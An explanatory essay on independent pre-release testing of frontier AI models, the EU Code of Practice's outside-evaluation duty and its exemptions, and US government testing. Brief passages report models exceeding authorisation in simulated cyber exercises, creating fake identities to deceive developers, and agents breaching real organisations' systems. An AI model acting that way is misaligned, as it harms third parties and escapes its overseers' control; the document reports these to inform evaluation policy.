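# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models before release, and arranging outside help before an emergency

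## What outside evaluators do before a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify changes every few months as companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new ones. These companies test their models in-house and also give many of them to people or organisations outside the company, called external evaluators, before customers can use them. Testing at this stage is called pre-deployment evaluation. The findings go first to the developer, which decides whether to release the model.

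Once a model is public, anyone can use it and search for weaknesses in its safeguards, including people who want to break into computer networks or make a pathogen. While a model is used only inside the company, its users are few and known, so the danger from malicious strangers is small, but the model may already be writing the company's code and running its experiments. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, says risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". By August 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model for which it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's own safety rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

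A test timed to the launch comes late for a model that its developer has already used internally for months. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, holds that open-ended testing by outsiders is most valuable on models that are close to deployment or already deployed, because results on earlier versions may reflect quirks of development. That is a reasonable concern about accuracy, but waiting leaves the months of internal use with less outside scrutiny.

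### What they test

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities to learn how much harm a model could do, or help someone do, if nothing held it back. Recently, the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network named Zero Energy and set OpenAI's models to break into it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network and planted no weak path. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models had their cyber safeguards off, so the result does not describe what the public could get from the released product. Nobody was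 defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that limit a user's access to those capabilities, and evaluators test them by trying to get past them. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts got past the cyber safeguards after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute could not verify the final version.

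Evaluators also test what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK's AI Security Institute gave it cyber exercises in which other AI models simulated the whole environment, and watched whether it would exceed what it was authorized to do. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, and that its unsanctioned activity included creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

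Each kind of test needs a different version of the model. Evaluators measuring capability want the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Those testing the safeguards need them on and in their release form, which may not exist until shortly before launch. Measuring a model's tendencies poses a different problem, because a model that detects a test may behave better, or perform worse, than it otherwise would.

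### Who does the testing

Government institutes do much of this work. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Carvao, 2025), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

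NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or absent safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private testers could offer. The two institutes also belong to a network founded in 2024, whose ten members include Kenya and Japan, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

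The three evaluators most often mentioned outside government are research organisations with nonprofit roots. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and has its own virology test for this.

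Commercial firms sell similar work. One of them, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% against 17% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". In the UK institute's tests, however, GPT-6 Astra beat the hardest network in every run it finished. The two reports give quite different impressions of the model's limits, which is a decent argument for using more than one tester.

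### How an engagement runs

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds little agreement on protocols, scope, or how results should reach the public. Still, the steps usually follow the same order. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Other developers' terms may differ.

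An outside evaluation starts with a contract, and the developer has more bargaining power because it chooses whom to invite. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's version covers its unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline on principle. The compensation does not depend on the results. Government institutes negotiate their own agreements, so their bargaining power is closer to the developer's.

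The developer also controls what evaluators can access. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are ready, or nearly ready, for the public. For tests that need more, it has provided early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development), helpful-only models (which answer any request, including harmful ones), and access to the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to get only the minimum information they need, with training data and model weights protected. In practice, this favours black-box access, to inputs and outputs, over white-box access to the model's internal workings.

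Outside evaluators' access to a model may depend on governments as well as the developer. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. By 11 October the administration had reversed course, according to a Telegraph story cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A month later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

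Evaluators have the most freedom in designing tests. In what OpenAI calls independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about an agreed area of risk. The evaluator also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. It can write better prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks or break its safeguards. If the evaluator does too little elicitation, a capable model looks harmless. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the upper limit of a model's abilities.

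In some engagements, the developer designs the evaluation. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked external reviewers to criticise the method. In another format, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. Both formats are useful, but neither involves an outside team building and running a complete test of its own.

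The evaluator then runs the tests, in an amount of time largely determined by the developer's launch date. To work within such limits, the AI Security Institute sorted its testing into tiers in 2024. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something worrying, specialists spent another week or two on manual work, and the deepest studies, some with human volunteers, took several weeks. By Constantin's account, the GPT-6.2 Astra tests on Zero Energy ran from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model launched in the middle of that month. The median successful run took 15.4 hours, so four days left little time to start again after a mistake.

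Evaluators are also responsible for containing the AI systems they test while the tests run. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most evaluation work by the start of October.

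The evaluator decides what goes into its private report to the developer, who then decides how to respond. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI changed its retraining method, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the rest. NIST describes a task force through which experts from across the US government take part in testing and give feedback, so findings from government evaluations can also reach officials, even if they are never made public.

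The developer reviews anything an evaluator plans to publish. OpenAI says this review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts, but its contract requires written approval before any publication or disclosure, and the published excerpts do not limit the grounds for refusal. The excerpts also define a non-public model as any version or snapshot that the public does not have on the proposed publication date. On a plain reading, an early checkpoint stays non-public after the finished product is on sale, and so does a helpful-only model, which customers never get. The results that depend most on special access would then stay under the developer's control longest. OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so having the power to refuse does not mean it routinely does so.

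Most readers see a summary written by the developer in the system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model. An evaluator with approval may add a longer report of its own. The UK institute also posts results on its own site, sometimes after the model's release. Its Zero Energy findings appeared on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

Under the voluntary arrangements described here, the developer decides whether to release a model. No evaluator can veto that decision, and evaluators have not generally claimed to be ready for that power. In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged that the science was not mature enough for outside tests to certify a model as safe. The Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal process, not a replacement for it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further and calls for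 independent external evaluators under specified conditions.

### Evaluation and its neighbours

People use the terms for outside scrutiny loosely. Ziosi and colleagues note that "external evaluations" and "technical audits" refer to much the same assessments in the literature, while the Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing out of its account of third-party assessment. The differences are easier to see side by side.

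| Kind of work | What outsiders examine | When | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour | Usually shortly before release, sometimes after | Test results and a reading of them |
| Audit | Whether a company meets stated requirements or keeps its own commitments | At set intervals, or when a rule demands it | A finding on compliance |
| Embedded assessment | A developer's systems, staff and documents, with employee-like access | Over a longer period, whether or not a release is near | A judgement on how the company handles risk in practice |
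| Incident investigation | One event and the records it left | After something goes wrong | An account of causes and remedies |

### History to 2024

These arrangements are recent, and those described here have since changed. OpenAI says it began giving outside groups early checkpoints with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Governments became involved that autumn, when Britain set up its institute. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed with its new American counterpart to test models jointly and share research and access.

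At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, 27 countries and the EU also recognised there that governments had a role in defining the thresholds at which a model's risks become unacceptable. In August 2024 the institute's American counterpart announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later they published another, on OpenAI's o1. Apollo Research also tested o1 and published its own report.

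## The case for a legal duty, and the European rule

Under voluntary testing, a developer can pick its evaluator, set the dates and skip outside testing when it is in a hurry. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that this leaves too much to the company whose product is being tested. They wrote for interface, a Berlin think tank, while independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, and they wanted the Code to require outside assessment before release. The final text of July 2025 contains such a duty, with two exemptions.

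### Why compel it

The argument starts with incentives. A developer earns money from a release and gains ground on its rivals, while most of the harm from a cyberattack or a pathogen would fall on people who never bought the product. Lawsuits and lost reputation would make the developer bear some of that harm, but probably not enough to make it as careful as the public would like. Soder and Oueslati add that anyone testing a general-purpose model has a lot of freedom in choosing the method. A developer can therefore make its model look less dangerous without falsifying anything, for example by choosing easier tasks or by stopping work on its prompts a week early.

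The historical examples cited are Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, but only Boeing fits well. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved misleading accounts for years. Those scandals are a warning that an outside check does little good if the checker depends on the company. At Boeing, the American aviation regulator had let the company's own staff do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX.

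Even honest teams can miss problems, because people who built a model share assumptions about what it can't do and tend to look for results that confirm their safeguards work. An outside team brings different tools and habits, and may notice what the developer's staff missed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, seem to share this worry. They ask for outside evaluations on top of internal ones, and they treat a missing outside evaluation as a source of uncertainty about the model.

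Outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about an unreleased model because they cannot run it. After release, they can test the public version, but usually not the version without safeguards. Soder and Oueslati worry most about small European companies that build products on these models. A start-up buying from a large AI company has to take the terms on offer, whereas a car maker can demand certificates from its suppliers. An independent test would give the start-up something to rely on, and would cost little compared with what the developer spends on training. Soder and Oueslati also use this argument to answer the objection that mandatory testing would stifle innovation.

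Competition discourages voluntary care. A developer that waits four weeks for outside results loses four weeks to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes the disadvantage. The heads of the leading companies appear to accept the general logic. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

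Soder and Oueslati also argue from precedent: EU law requires third-party assessment of high-risk medical devices and machines, including syringes and boilers, and they see no reason to exempt AI models. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because inspectors can check a boiler against a settled standard, whereas the UK institute judged in 2024 that the science was too immature to certify an AI model as safe. Their comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act is better. The Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo outside scrutiny every year, although few organisations had experience of such work when the law created the demand for it.

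### Where the duty comes from

The EU's AI Act does not itself require developers to use outside evaluators. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Someone reading only the Act could reasonably conclude that good internal testing is enough.

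The duty to use outsiders is in the Code, which is voluntary. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, although Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. By August 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had also signed, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused.

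Meta still has to satisfy Article 55 for any model the article covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. A company outside the Code could argue that its internal tests are good enough, and the Commission would then have to judge whether they are, probably by comparing them with what the Code requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

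### What Appendix 3.5 requires

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to the developer's staff. The evaluators must have the necessary expertise, protect information and keep it confidential, and be financially independent of the developer and outside its control. Their tests must meet the same scientific standards as the internal ones, including a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities. The appendix sets no minimum number of evaluators.

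The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least these:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

A developer may therefore need outsiders for cyberattacks and be exempt for manipulation.

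Outside evaluation is one step in the Code's full systemic risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before placing a model on the EU market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them with the help of the evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, and whether and how the outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead, though here too the evaluators cannot veto that decision.

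The Code requires less while a model is still in development. Signatories choose when to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which need not follow Appendix 3 and so need not involve outsiders. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment earlier. Otherwise, a developer could apparently use a powerful model internally for months with no outside test and still comply with Appendix 3.5. This gap is significant because a model could escape human control before it goes on sale.

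### The exemption for similarly safe models

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. This is reasonable, since a smaller, cheaper version of a well-tested model probably adds little risk. The Code's recitals also accept that developers need not repeat assessments that still apply.

Appendix 2 sets conditions for the reference model. It must have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must know the model in detail, which the Code presumes for the developer's own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

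The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, every score is equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
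3. The developer knows of no difference in, for example, architecture, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

Where measurements are noisy or information is missing, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin. It must also justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to take the newer model off the market in the meantime.

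The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares the Code with the practice of eight developers, describes the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That is too generous, because the developer makes the comparison itself and a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation.

### A worked example

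Suppose a developer already sells Model A. Outside evaluators tested it, the full assessment found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the report. The successor, Model B, has the same architecture but more training, and it can work unattended for about twice as long. The developer runs quick benchmarks, each with an error of about one percentage point. The scores here are invented.

| Risk | Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
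|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws in software | 48% | 57% |
| Cyberattack | Writing code to exploit known flaws | 62% | 63% |
| Biological attack | Solving problems in virology experiments | 70% | 70% |
| Biological attack | Correcting laboratory protocols | 66% | 65% |

Model B is not exempt from outside evaluation for cyberattack risk. Its exploit score matches Model A's within measurement error, but its score for finding flaws is nine points higher, and the Code requires all the relevant scores to be level or lower. To call nine points a minor increase, the developer would have to show that the gain does not materially increase the risk, which is hard to argue for a model that also works unattended for twice as long. A model that can complete an intrusion may also enable a kind of attack that Model A could not.

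The two models score equally on biology, but the developer still has to consider Model B's longer working time. Model A might answer a novice's questions one by one, while Model B might manage the whole project. If the developer has good grounds to rule out a material change of that kind, Model B is exempt from outside testing for biological risk before release.

The choice of benchmark can hide a large difference in ability. If the developer had used an old, easy cyber test, Model A might have scored 97% and Model B 98%, a gap within the margin of error. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks to prevent this. But the developer selects them, and a test that was hard for one model can be nearly useless for evaluating its successor.

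Scheduling is also a problem, because final scores may arrive only a few weeks before launch, which is late to start looking for an evaluator. A sensible developer would therefore begin the search before it knows whether it needs one.

### When the developer finds no evaluator

Appendix 3.5 also excuses a signatory that fails to appoint qualified independent evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search, but does not require that method or define "early".

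The words "fail to appoint" could cover both a case where no evaluator applies and one where an evaluator applies but rejects the developer's fee, timetable or control over publication. The appendix doesn't directly settle whether the developer qualifies for the exemption in the second case. However, the Code instructs signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, a developer that offered unreasonable terms should not qualify.

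A developer using this exemption must still carry out its own evaluations to the full standard and account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Code gives no formula for doing so, but its general method suggests an approach. Signatories normally define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. They also keep a safety margin to allow for errors, such as tests that understate what a model can do.

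Suppose a developer's own tests put a model just below the tier for serious cyber risk. If an outside team had confirmed the result, the developer might reasonably treat the model as below that tier. Without confirmation, it should widen the margin, which may move the model into the higher tier and require the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. A developer that keeps the same margin it would have used with confirmation has arguably not met the condition.

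The exemptions also have different effects after release. The Code separately requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty still applies if a signatory searched for evaluators before launch and failed to find them, but it doesn't apply to a risk for which the model was found to be similarly safe. In that case, outsiders may have no right to access the version with the fewest safeguards at any stage.

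### How the wording changed

The first draft, published in November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the draft named the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. People could disagree about how much testing would be "sufficient".

Soder and Oueslati published their case in March 2025, during the last round of drafting. They described mandatory third-party assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the process, with growing opposition from industry. As they understood it, the assessment would include a review of the company's risk management and tests of the model. They proposed assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and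 governments to help fund a market for them.

The final text has much in common with that proposal. It makes outside evaluation the default and mentions a call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, or four weeks. But it gives the call only as an example, and it allows the similarly-safe exemption, which Soder and Oueslati had not proposed. The duty in Appendix 3.5 covers only tests of the model. The appendix has a short list of qualifications instead of an accreditation scheme, and the developer decides who meets them. The AI Office is no longer listed as a possible tester, although the Commission has its own power to evaluate models under the Act.

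### Enforcement so far

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

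A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission runs its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists the appointment of independent experts among the matters the regulation covers. This could matter a good deal for the exemptions, since it lets the Commission get an outside evaluation by people the developer did not choose.

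The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. She told Euractiv that not every developer had received a request (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine.

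In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

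The investigations have exposed a dispute about how early the law applies. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market, and said experts had no clear consensus on models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office may be unable to require outside evaluation of a model that the developer uses only internally.

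No developer appears to have said publicly that it relied on either exemption from Appendix 3.5. This is weak evidence that none has, because a developer would justify an exemption in its Model Report to the AI Office, and the public does not normally see the full report.

### Do the exemptions empty the rule?

A critic could say that Appendix 3.5 lets the developer decide whether the rule applies to it. The developer chooses the benchmarks, compares its own models and judges whether an improvement is minor. Even if the new model is clearly stronger, the developer can advertise for outside evaluators for 20 business days, fail to agree terms with any of them and release the model without their evaluation.

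The exemptions could also build on each other. A model released after a failed search may count as having completed the full assessment, which would make it eligible as a safe reference model. Its successors could then skip outside testing by being compared with a model that no outsider ever tested. Using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next looks harder to justify, since Appendix 2 treats the exempted work as incomplete. It would have been better to rule out both routes explicitly.

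Defenders of the search exemption reply that there were too few evaluators in 2025. Even Soder and Oueslati, who wanted external evaluation to be compulsory, accepted an exemption for this reason, and they expected a firm default to draw new organisations into the market. A rule with no exemption could have delayed a release because a handful of small teams were busy, or pushed developers to hire anyone willing to sign. I find this a good defence of the search exemption as a temporary measure, but it doesn't support the exemption for similarly safe models, which depends on the argument about duplicate work.

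The defence is weaker at the end of 2026, at least for some risks. Between them, the best-known evaluators cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. None specialises in the manipulation of large populations, so a developer might honestly fail to find a qualified evaluator for that. Even a well-known evaluator may be busy in the weeks before a launch, and the Code's requirements on qualification and independence further limit the choice. Still, a large developer should have a hard time convincing the AI Office that it could find nobody to test for cyberattacks.

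The exemption for similarly safe models probably does little harm with new flagships, because developers release those for being better than the last. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests, for example, was too large to call negligible. The exemption suits cheaper variants and small updates. It is harder to apply to frequent upgrades like Model B, each somewhat stronger than the last, because whether they qualify depends on the choice of benchmark and on whether a small evaluation unit has time to check. Without rewriting the Code, the AI Office could publish guidance on what counts as a minor increase and ask any developer that reports a failed search to show the terms it offered.

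## The case for government testing and licensed verifiers in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to let outsiders test a model before release. Supporters of such a law disagree about who should do the testing. Some think the government should test models itself, because it has secret information that private testers lack and earns nothing from a release. Others want it to license private organisations, which can hire people and change their methods faster than an agency can. In 2026 the federal government moved towards the first approach, largely in secret, while California and Connecticut passed laws closer to the second.

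### What a government tester offers

A tester has to know how nuclear weapons are built to judge whether a model gives dangerous help with one, and much of that knowledge is classified. A private evaluator without clearance may be able to tell whether an answer sounds plausible, but not whether it supplies the step that a real weapons programme was missing. Similarly, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, has seen cyberattacks that commercial testers have not. A government tester also doesn't need the developer's goodwill to win its next contract.

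Supporters borrow approaches to oversight from other industries. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the Pentagon, which stations its own staff in contractors' factories to oversee work during production. The paper proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and that independent examiners inside the companies check those safeguards.

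Current arrangements are more modest. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the new agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST also says the Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In its announcement, NIST mentions no minimum testing period or power to delay a release, and refers only to "voluntary product improvements".

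Government has no commercial stake in the models it tests, but it has other interests in them. The Pentagon buys AI, and the White House wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in that race. A tester who answers to the White House could come under pressure to go easy on a model as well as to be hard on one.

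### The 30-day framework

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, and together they can choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

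The order allows access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and public release may come later still. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". The order sets no minimum, so two days of access would satisfy it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, although CAISI can still examine other risks under its own agreements. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, a consulting role.

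The administration finished the framework by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced it did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The text was still unpublished more than a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

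In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been at risk of losing access to American models weeks earlier. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding the details.

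### Is it licensing?

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another article in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have authorised either, because it cites no statute that would support a permit requirement, and courts would quickly block one without statutory support.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

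*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author had predicted such a regime when Trump signed the order, and considered the prediction confirmed by late June.

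OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this reading. Two weeks after Anthropic lost two models to export controls, OpenAI, which had lost none, limited its own launch and waited for approval to go further. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. "Licensing in practice" is a fair name for what happened that June and July. It is harder to say whether the name still fits, because the rules are secret. A developer that refuses a test today breaks no published requirement, but it cannot know what the consequences would be.

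Many of the critics want the government to have some power of this kind, under better rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but calls the new system arbitrary and objects that it acts after the fact. The first Just Security article praises the cyber benchmark as a foundation for mandatory review and regrets that the order did not make review binding. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

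### Political pressure on the testers

A government that can hold back a product has leverage over its maker. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could first extract concessions that serve the public and later restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election as a "trusted partner", while the Democratic National Committee does not. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under a secret framework.

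The treatment of Anthropic illustrates this worry. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February, and Transformer suspected that the June withdrawal had more to do with that dispute than with the model. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate, since Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had dangerous hacking abilities. A published test result and a stated threshold would help outsiders distinguish a security decision from a punishment.

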